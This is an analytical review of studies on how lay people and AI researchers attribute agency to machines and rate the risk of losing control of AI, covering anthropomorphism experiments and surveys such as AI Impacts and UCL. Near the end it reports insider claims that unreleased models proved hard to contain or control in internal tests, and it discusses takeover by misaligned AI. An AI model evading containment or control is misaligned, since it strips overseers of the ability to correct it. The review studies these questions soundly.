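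Despite these problems, the experiment comes closer than most studies of threat to addressing one kind of loss of control. The statements concern control over government decisions, not over AI systems, but the warning about dependency describes a situation that people can no longer easily reverse. This resembles "passive" loss of control, in which no machine rebels. Lay people evidently can worry about it when someone explains it, but the experiment does not show how many would have thought of it unprompted.

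### Framing AI as an agent or a tool

Experiments that change how AI is described and then ask about policy have produced mixed results. Autonomy did not significantly raise support for bans in the Corion experiments, but it did increase opposition to robotics research in the 2017 study by Złotowski and colleagues. The robots in that study could ignore human commands, which is a more direct reason to stop building them than anything Corion did. The policy question also matched the material more closely, since participants watched robots and were asked about robotics research, while those in the Corion experiments read about an office assistant and were asked about enhanced humans.

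Describing a threat that doesn't require a machine with its own goals can also change some people's opinions on policy. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024) in which a description of AI automation replacing jobs increased support for regulation among people with more knowledge of technology.

Most of these studies measure how much regulation people want, but perceived agency may have more influence on which kind they want. Suppose one person reads an account of the OpenAI incident that focuses on what the agents did, and another reads one that focuses on the company's poor security. Both could want the same amount of regulation, but the first might prefer limits on training more capable agents, while the second might prefer security audits and fines. If these differences cancelled out, average support across all the policies would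 be the same for both accounts, and a researcher who looked only at that average would wrongly conclude that the wording made no difference.

The same could be true of the public as a whole. The 52% who told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about human misuse and the 33% who were more concerned about autonomous agents can easily agree on independent safety standards, but they may disagree about whether to release a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it). A company that keeps a powerful model to itself removes much of the risk from criminals, but this helps against the danger from the model itself only as long as the company can contain it.

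## Does technical training change how much agency people see?

Most of the people in these experiments and polls had no technical training in AI. People who build AI systems or advise governments about them might see less agency in a machine because they know how it works, or they might see just as much or more.

Technical training could correct the intuition that machines have agency. A roboticist who knows that a robot turned its head because a program drove a motor has a mechanical explanation and doesn't need a mental one. The three-factor theory predicts this effect, because people who understand a machine have less reason to think of it as a person.

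Training could also suppress the intuition without removing it. The roboticist would still get the impression that the robot looked round out of curiosity, then remember the motor and give the mechanical answer. In that case, the roboticist should go back to the mental explanation when there is no time to remember the motor.

Third, technical training may entrench the intuition by giving people reasons for it. Someone who always felt that a chess program "wants" to win may learn that its developers rewarded it for winning and decide that the feeling was right.

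The table gives the amount of agency that trained people should see under each hypothesis, compared with untrained people.

| Hypothesis | With time to think | In a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Less | Less |
| Suppression | Less | Nearly as much |
| Entrenchment | As much or more | As much or more |

An ordinary survey gives people time to think, so it can't distinguish correction, where training removes the intuition, from suppression, where people still have the intuition but override it. Entrenchment, where training gives people reasons for an intuition they already had, is also hard to establish, because an expert who sees agency in AI may have been persuaded by the reasons without ever having had the intuition.

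### Scientists in a hurry

The best evidence for suppression comes from research on how people explain nature rather than machines. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Kelemen, Rottman and Seston asked physical scientists from leading American universities to judge statements that give natural things a purpose, such as "the earth has an ozone layer to protect it from UV light". The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, but it doesn't exist for that purpose. Some scientists had to answer quickly, while others had no time limit.

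The scientists who had to hurry accepted more of these mistaken purposes. They remained accurate on control statements, so they were not simply making more mistakes generally. Undergraduates and other adults of the scientists' age showed the same pattern.

The scientists accepted fewer mistaken purposes overall than those two groups, but in a second study they did no better than humanities scholars. The British Psychological Society interpreted this to mean that further education of any kind masks the belief in purposes, but only up to a point. Knowledge of physics is unlikely to explain why both groups of academics accepted fewer, since a literature professor has presumably not studied the ozone layer. The difference might instead reflect the kind of person who becomes an academic.

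Rottman, one of the three researchers, later called the effect of time pressure robust and cited further American and Irish samples, but also reported an unpublished failure to replicate it (Rottman, 2017).

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, looked for the same kind of conflict in ten subjects, including astronomy, evolution and mechanics. They asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. The scientific and intuitive answers were the same for half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and different for the other half, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun".

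Students judged 84% of the statements correctly when science and intuition agreed, and 63% when they conflicted. They took about 3.3 seconds and 3.8 seconds, respectively. Some of the wrong answers may only mean that the students had never learned the science, so the delay is better evidence of suppression. In nine of the ten subjects, students were significantly slower on the conflicting statements even when the researchers counted only correct answers. They apparently knew the right answer but needed extra time to overrule the wrong one. (Scientific American describes a later version of the study with 150 students.)

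Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tested 138 undergraduates before and after a tutorial that refuted common misconceptions about life and matter. The students became more accurate on counterintuitive statements but no faster. This suggests that they still had to overrule their intuitions, since removing those intuitions should have made them faster.

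A tutorial is much shorter than a scientific career, but Shtulman and Young also describe research in which science professors were slower and less accurate on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones. They warn that many scientists in such studies were answering questions outside their own field. A physicist who works on string theory may think about moss and ozone no more often than anyone else. AI researchers who judge AI are closer to their own field, so their intuitions may persist less than the research on scientists suggests.

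Machines also differ from moss in having purposes, which their makers gave them. An alarm clock does ring to wake people up, but it would be a mistake to think that the clock wants to wake them. Thinking that an AI agent wants something is less clearly a mistake, since experts disagree about whether such systems have goals.

There is less evidence of suppression in judgments about machines. Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment that timed people on the InStance test, in which they choose between mechanical and mental explanations of what the robot iCub does. People took about as long to choose a mechanical explanation as a mental one. Mechanical choices should have taken longer if people first had to overrule a mental explanation. This is weak evidence against suppression, though the participants were not robot experts, who would have more knowledge to help them overrule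 a mental explanation.

*The Embodied Hijack*, a theoretical paper, cites a review that found that people consistently attribute beliefs and goals to systems they acknowledge have neither. This could be an intuition that persists despite what people know, or just a convenient way of talking. A better test would ask AI engineers to judge statements such as "The agent wanted to get round the restriction", with and without time pressure.

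### Roboticists and psychotherapists

To find out whether the type of education matters, Roselli and colleagues recruited 16 roboticists and 17 psychotherapists to take the InStance test. The roboticists had or were studying for a doctorate, and the therapists had completed or were attending a psychotherapy school, so both groups had spent a similar number of years in education. The researchers analysed the scores of the 12 roboticists and 14 therapists who completed the whole test.

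The roboticists averaged 36.7 out of 100 and the therapists 51.9, so the therapists leaned more towards mental explanations. The difference is large (d ≈ 0.96) but very uncertain because the sample was so small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 28 points.

Roselli and colleagues simulated the comparison 10,000 times and found a significant difference in 66% of the runs. They based the simulation on the averages and spreads they had observed, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. If the true difference is smaller than the one they observed, a repeat of the study would be less likely to detect it.

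Even if the difference is real, robotics training may not be the main cause. The 106 people who took the original version of the test averaged 40.7, so the roboticists scored 4 points below them and the therapists 11 points above. The comparison is rough, because Roselli and colleagues played the explanations aloud, while the original test showed them on the screen. Still, it suggests that the therapists may have been the unusual group, since their job is to explain people's behavior by their thoughts and feelings.

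The groups also differed in sex and age. All 14 therapists were women, while 9 of the 12 roboticists were men, and the therapists were about six years older on average. Roselli and colleagues ran extra analyses of sex and age, but with only three women among the roboticists, the effects of sex and profession are hard to separate.

People also choose their professions. A teenager who likes to take things apart may become a roboticist, and one who wonders why people behave as they do may become a therapist, so they might have scored differently on the test before either had any training. The researchers also recorded brain activity at rest and found that therapists had stronger gamma waves, a fast rhythm that some studies link to thinking about other minds. This difference, too, could have existed before the training. The researchers had also expected a difference in the slower beta waves but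 did not find one.

Roselli and colleagues mention earlier research in which people with fewer years of education were more likely to explain a robot's behaviour in terms of mental states. This is consistent with correction. It also resembles the result for humanities scholars, because the education need not have been technical.

### A lecture on how robots work

An experiment in Italian high schools partly avoided the problem of self-selection by testing the same students before and after they learned about robots. The students, aged 18 and 19, attended a 45-minute presentation on what robots can do and how people use them. It ended with two videos of a person watching films with the robot iCub. The first showed the scene as that person saw it, and the second showed an experimenter in another room controlling what the robot said and did. The researchers wanted to show that a robot is a machine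 with no will of its own.

The students completed half of the InStance test before the lecture and half after. The researchers expected scores to fall, but they rose by about 7 points on average. The table separates the students by type of school. The figures for the purely scientific school are calculated from the published averages, which don't list them separately.

| School | Students | Before | After |
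|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 56 | 34.5 | 41.7 |
| Technical or scientific-technical | 37 | 39.8 | 53.9 |
| Purely scientific | 41 | 30.6 | 30.9 |

The technical students saw more intention in the robot than the art students did, but only when the 41 students from the purely scientific school are left out. This difference is the opposite of what we would expect if technical training corrected the tendency to see agency in machines. With those 41 included, the scientific and technical students scored almost the same as the art students, both before and after the lecture. The published p-value for the difference without them is below 0.0001, but the test statistic beside it implies about 0.015, which is much weaker evidence for a comparison made after leaving out half of a group.

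The purely scientific students also fit least well with the idea that learning about robots makes people see more intention in them, since their average score hardly changed after the lecture. The technical students' scores rose twice as much as the art students', but the difference was not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that a technical education changed how students responded to the lecture.

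The experiment also had no group that skipped the lecture. The two halves of the test used different scenarios, and some scenarios prompt mental explanations far more than others. If the second half had more of these, scores would have risen even without the lecture. That explanation doesn't easily account for the purely scientific students' results either, assuming they answered the same halves in the same order.

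The researchers suggest that people come to like what they have seen more often, and that students who had grown to like the robot may have treated it more like a person. Another possibility is that the students had a human operator in mind, since they had just learned from the videos that a person may be controlling the robot from another room. If iCub stares at some coins because its operator is curious, then "curiosity" is a good explanation.

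To check this, the researchers compared scenarios where iCub is with a person to scenarios where it is alone, and scores rose in both. But this is a poor test of the idea, because a hidden operator could be controlling the robot in either case. A lecture without the second video would be a better test.

These students had also chosen their schools, so their starting scores provide a rough check on self-selection. If people drawn to technical work already see less intention in machines, the technical students should have started below the art students. They started 5 points above, a difference that chance could easily explain. Few of the technical students will become roboticists, though, so this is weak evidence about who takes a doctorate in robotics.

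The two InStance experiments may not contradict each other, because a 45-minute presentation about robots is very different from years of building them. Roselli and colleagues cite an experiment in which a longer series of repetitive interactions with a robot made people less likely to see intention in it. People might find robots more interesting after an introduction but more boring after long experience, which would explain the different results. Neither experiment followed anyone long enough to test this.

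It is also unclear whether either result applies to AI researchers. A roboticist can usually explain why iCub moved its arm by looking at the program, but even experts often can't explain why a language model does what it does.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT

People can become familiar with AI without learning how it works. About two-thirds of the 300 US residents Colombatto and Fleming surveyed thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024). Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that frequent users were more likely to think so.

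In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, heavier users of ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to it, whereas they should have been more sceptical if familiarity corrected intuitions about machines. But using ChatGPT is not technical training. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review, describes what appears to be the same result as an increase among people "more familiar with AI systems", which could mislead readers into thinking that the more knowledgeable participants saw more consciousness. Colombatto and Fleming also asked mainly about feelings and other experiences, so their survey does not establish that heavy users see more agency.

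The review also describes the Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient because it could discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim. The case shows that technical knowledge does not always prevent someone from seeing a mind in a chatbot, but it became famous partly because it was unusual.

### AI researchers and the public

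Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked the same questions of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. The researchers had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and the US adults were chosen to be representative. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which one can see, hear or feel pleasure and pain. This is close to what psychologists call Experience, and is different from agency.

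The median AI researcher put the probability that AI already had subjective experience at 1%, compared with 5% for the public. But the overall difference between the groups was small (d of about 0.16), because the means were 12.5% and 16.3% and answers varied widely within both groups. The public's median of 5% is compatible with two-thirds of people attributing "some" consciousness to ChatGPT, because someone who thinks there is a small chance that it is conscious can count towards the two-thirds.

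Researchers were more open than the public to machines eventually having experiences. Their median estimates were a 70% chance that AI would have experiences by 2100 and a 10% chance that it never would, compared with 60% and 25% for the public. Technical training doesn't seem to convince people that a machine can't have a mind.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked about capacities closer to agency and reported the answers in their supplement. For each capacity, respondents chose the earliest year in which they thought an AI system was more than 50% likely to have it, or "never".

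| Capacity | Already in 2024: researchers | Already in 2024: public | Never: researchers | Never: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 40% | 59% | 1% | 6% |
| Motivation and action | 26% | 14% | 6% | 27% |
| Subjective experience | 17% | 18% | 12% | 24% |
| Free will | 10% | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Emotions | 6% | 5% | 26% | 52% |

"Motivation and action" is the capacity most relevant to loss of control, and researchers were nearly twice as likely as the public to think that AI already had it. The gap of 12 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Simple correction predicts that researchers would be less likely than the public to think this. Suppression predicts the same, because the researchers were not answering under time pressure. The result fits entrenchment better, but it also fits the idea that researchers had noticed something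 about AI systems that the public had not.

Researchers may also mean less than the public does by words like "agent" and "motivated". In AI research, an "agent" can be any program that takes in information and acts to bring about some outcome, and a program that maximises a reward might count as motivated. Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents which capacities something needs to have agency. About 70% of both researchers and the public said it needs motivation and action. But the public's idea of an agent was closer to a person, with 72% saying it needs free will and 43% saying it needs emotions, compared with 50% and 23% of researchers.

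A habit of using all mental words loosely can't fully explain this, because researchers were no more likely than the public to think AI already had free will or subjective experience, and they were less likely to think it had intelligence. They could still have a looser idea of motivation in particular. Asking both groups to predict what a system will do would avoid much of this problem. For example, they could estimate how likely an AI agent is to look for another way to do a task when a restriction blocks the first one.

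The comparison also can't isolate the effect of training. The researchers came from several countries, while the public sample was American, and people who expect machines to have minds may be more likely to go into AI. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. However, it said only that the survey was related to AI, so those with strong opinions about machine minds had no special reason to reply.

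The public was also more likely than researchers to agree that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it (59% versus 46%). Fourteen percent of the public and 25% of researchers disagreed. The question was a hypothetical comparison, so the answers don't measure how dangerous either group thinks AI is.

One reason for the gap may be that researchers separate what a machine can do from what it feels. Among respondents who gave an opinion, 73% of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist as well as a skilled human does, compared with 46% of researchers. For running a political campaign, the figures were 35% and 21%. Only 10% of researchers thought an AI would need subjective experience to accumulate vast wealth. People who think a machine must feel to act like a person may take signs of feeling as a warning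 about what it can do. The absence of those signs is less reassuring if one thinks a machine can get rich and run a campaign without feeling.

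## How AI researchers rate the risk, compared with the public

Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In one, half the researchers put at least a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. In the other, only about 3% named existential risk (a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future) as their biggest worry about AI. Campaigners on either side of the argument over whether experts fear losing control of AI can therefore find a survey to quote.

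### The surveys

The 5% figure comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, which wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. The survey asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some people gave much higher numbers. Nearly all respondents also estimated the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability they gave for an "extremely bad" effect, for which the survey's example was human extinction, was also 5%.

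The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London (UCL). The team invited 99,516 randomly chosen researchers who had published AI papers to answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The table lists some of the categories.

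| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

AI safety researchers rate the risk much higher than AI researchers in general do. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk attending an invitation-only gathering gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

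| Survey | Date | Respondents | Share of those invited | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading venues | 15% | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 4% | Greatest worry about AI | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
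| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 people at one gathering | Not reported | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |

The UCL team reports a 7.6% response rate, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people in the analysis are about 4% of those invited. This group is broader than the AI Impacts sample because it includes scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI.

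### A small chance and a bigger worry

A researcher can think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and still worry most about criminals using AI, because criminals are already using it.

The AI Impacts survey shows this pattern within a single sample. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. 86% said the spread of false information deserves substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario, and 73% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. When the scenarios are ranked by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, and powerful systems with the wrong goals reducing people's role in decisions came tenth.

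Grace and colleagues also showed respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI could carry out a request exactly as stated and still produce a result nobody wanted. A small majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

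Some people may have expressed the same fear in both surveys. For example, a researcher might worry about extinction from a virus that terrorists build with AI, but not about loss of control. Because the main extinction question names no cause, that researcher could answer 5% to it and "malicious use" in the UCL survey.

Another version of the AI Impacts question named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Its median was 10%, twice that of the general question, although a single cause of extinction can't be more likely than extinction from all causes. Different people answered each version, and the share giving at least 10% was 51% for the version about control and 47% for the general one. Chance could explain that small difference, which was enough to double the median because many people choose round numbers such as 5 and 10. The higher median is therefore weak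 evidence that the mention of control frightened people. It is safer to conclude that researchers gave no sign of thinking that loss of control accounts for only a small part of the risk.

The UCL percentage also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes doing most of the sorting and warns that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because more people worried about control or alignment. The team's example of "disempowerment" is about humans losing power as AI systems become more capable, which also belongs with loss of control. Existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment together account for at most 8.4% of answers. But similar grouping also raises the figure for misuse. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so loss of control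 stays well behind.

In one sample of AI researchers, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In another, no more than 8.4% named loss of control as their greatest worry. If the two samples have similar views, about half of AI researchers give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance but worry most about something other than loss of control. These answers are consistent but a little odd together. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and it is hard to see fraud or fake videos doing more harm than that. Researchers who took their number literally and measured worry by expected harm would mostly have named extinction. They may worry more about what is near and likely, have outcomes less severe than extinction in mind, or not have thought hard about the number.

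AI safety leaders also judge the size of a risk separately from what to do about it. At the February gathering, 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from seizing power with AI, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship. They leaned slightly towards fewer resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI. The question was about changes to current spending, so some may have thought that misalignment already gets a larger share.

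### Are the forecasts worth having?

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that the AI Impacts survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and left no room for other ways of describing the risk. As a result, they say, it revealed very little about how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

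Some of the people AI Impacts invited to take its survey had similar complaints, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

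The assumption Dietterich objected to probably has little effect on the headline figure, because it applied only to the question about long-run effects. The separate extinction questions did not include it and gave much the same answers. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. When respondents can imagine any mechanism they like, two researchers who both say 5% may have entirely different mechanisms in mind.

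AI Impacts' *FAQ* accepts that the forecasts are rough but argues that they are still useful for two reasons. First, people used to say that nobody working in AI worried about existential risk, which would have been reassuring, and the survey showed that this was false. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, stated or not, and thousands of informed guesses are probably better than one unstated guess.

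The first of these arguments is sound, and would be even if the true median were 2%. The second holds only if the numbers are at least roughly right, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every task better than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

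Estimates of very small probabilities can be even less stable. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues that both the paper and the *FAQ* discuss, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. This is a reasonable defence of the median, but it doesn't show that small differences between surveys are meaningful.

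The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. AI Impacts paid participants, sent many reminders and described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It criticised the UCL survey for its 4% response rate and for reporting no attempt to reduce or measure bias from people who didn't answer. It also called the selection of invitees opaque, but the 2026 paper explains this in detail.

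Even a response rate of 15% leaves plenty of room for bias. Concerned researchers might have been keener to take part, but the median risk estimate was still 5% among people who had given the social effects of smarter-than-human machines little or no thought, and who are unlikely to have joined because of strong fears. The survey also misses researchers like Dietterich, who refuse to take part because they reject the premise. Based on a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts suggests that up to 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions.

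As a rough calculation, suppose that all of these refusers would have given an extremely bad outcome no chance, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. Among respondents, 58% gave it at least a 5% chance. Including the refusers lowers this to about 53% of everyone invited, so the median stays at 5%. The median would fall below 5% only if the refusers made up more than about 16% of non-respondents. The result is therefore fairly robust, though less so than a sample of 2,778 might suggest.

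The UCL question is limited too, because it asks for only one worry. The answers show what comes to mind first, but not how likely people think their other worries are. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from these answers that researchers tend to see AI as "normal" technology. One respondent did explicitly dismiss "super intelligent gone-rogue AI", but most people who wrote about misuse or jobs gave no opinion on it. A survey could settle much of this by asking the same people both questions.

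### Researchers see more benefits than the public

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL expected researchers and the public to have very different opinions, and they do on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of people in the UK in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from 92 countries, though the UCL team found no substantial differences between those in the UK and the rest.

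Researchers may be more likely to say that the benefits outweigh the risks because they expect much larger benefits, even if they rate the risks as high as the public does. The rest of the survey suggests that this explains much of the gap. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. When both groups picked possible harms from a list, their top three were the same: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

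Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, found a similar pattern in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists. They used latent profile analysis, which groups respondents with similar patterns of answers, and compared the scientists with a sample of the public.

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
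| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, and scientists were about twice as likely as the public to hold this view. A single question about the balance of risks and benefits would not reveal this, because a scientist who saw both as high could give the same answer as one who saw little risk. Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, also found its 1,013 experts more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

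None of these comparisons concerns loss of control or extinction in particular. On extinction, the public does seem more pessimistic than researchers. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 47.9% of US adults agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Grace and colleagues instead asked researchers for probabilities, and the mean answer was 16.2%. At most about 32% of the researchers could have thought such an outcome at least as likely as not, because a larger share answering 50% or higher would have raised the mean above 16.2% even if everyone else had answered zero. The true share is probably much smaller. Some of the difference between the public and researchers may come from people's tendency to agree with statements in surveys.

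Rating risk in words rather than percentages makes researchers and the public harder to compare. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. A researcher who puts the chance at 5% might also call that moderate, or even high, since most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

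In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. In the UCL survey, more researchers named public misunderstanding of AI as their greatest worry than named existential risk. Neither result shows that the public is wrong. A researcher could also think that people fear the wrong scenario and still give a different catastrophe a 5% chance.

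### Enthusiasts and worriers

Researchers might be more optimistic than the public because of what they know, or because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers. Suppose 100 students are hopeful about AI and 100 are worried, and 20 of the hopeful ones and 10 of the worried ones go into AI research. Two-thirds of the new researchers will be hopeful, even if their training changes no one's mind.

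*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Financial incentives could also make the answers more optimistic, because people whose salaries depend on AI have a reason to think well of it.

Selection works in the opposite direction in AI safety. Few people would spend a career trying to prevent a catastrophe they thought had a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The organisers of the February gathering, which was about existential risk, also chose whom to invite. The 25% median is therefore a poor guide to what an average researcher would conclude after studying the arguments, though it reflects the beliefs of people who have acted on them.

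*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of a self-selected audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% band, well above even the safety leaders' 25%. The questions and time frames differed, but the result is a reason not to treat high estimates as a sign of expertise.

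It is hard to tell whether researchers' views come from what they learn or from who chooses to enter the field. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have read about the subject because they were already worried. Similarly, 5% of UCL respondents who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Separating the two explanations would require surveying students before they choose a field and again several years later, including those who went into something else.

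Until then, neither the 5% nor the 25% should be treated as the estimate people hold once they understand AI. Selection probably lowers the general researchers' figure and raises the safety leaders' figure, but nobody has measured by how much. Averaging the two would not remove the bias.

### What practitioners have said since

The large surveys predate the AI systems of 2026, and researchers misjudged how fast those systems would arrive. In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In a 2025 survey that the forecasting review describes, a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30% chance by 2040 of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions chosen in 2000. An unreleased Anthropic model proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November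 2026. Researchers who expected decades to prepare might rate the risk differently today, though misjudging the speed of progress doesn't mean they misjudged the danger.

Recent evidence from practitioners is more alarming but less systematic. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical that this automation would lead to explosive growth than staff at the leading companies were. The concerns interviewees raised most often, concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view, are mainly about what people and companies will do.

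In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Because they asked for the means to slow development but not for a slowdown now, people with quite different estimates of the danger could sign. The list of signatures also leaves out employees who disagreed with the statement.

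Some well-known researchers have gone further. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His view is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to work on AI safety. The word "now" suggests that he has changed his mind, which is more informative because this selection effect explains a change of mind less easily than a high estimate.

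Opinion among AI researchers in general may have shifted too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. Differences in wording and sampling could explain some of the change. If the shift is real, researchers have moved closer to the public. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

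The most dramatic account is the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on conversations with more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

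Testimony from two dozen people can establish that a debate is going on, but not how many of their colleagues are on each side, and those who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a journalist. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. But some of these people have direct knowledge of systems that nobody in the large surveys had seen, and a few of them may be able to tell us more about how those systems behave in tests than thousands of outside researchers.

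In response to the concern, OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Either company could find out how common the fear is among its technical staff by having an independent organisation ask all of them the AI Impacts questions anonymously and publish the answers and the response rate.

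## AI as tool or agent: what divides the experts

Experts who disagree about the danger of AI may be picturing different things. Some expect future AI to remain a tool that people can put down when they like, while others expect it to act on drives of its own. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for this division in a survey of 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

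### The tool view and the agent view

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% took part. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections and members of ERA:AI, the Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that supported the survey. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from that fellowship.

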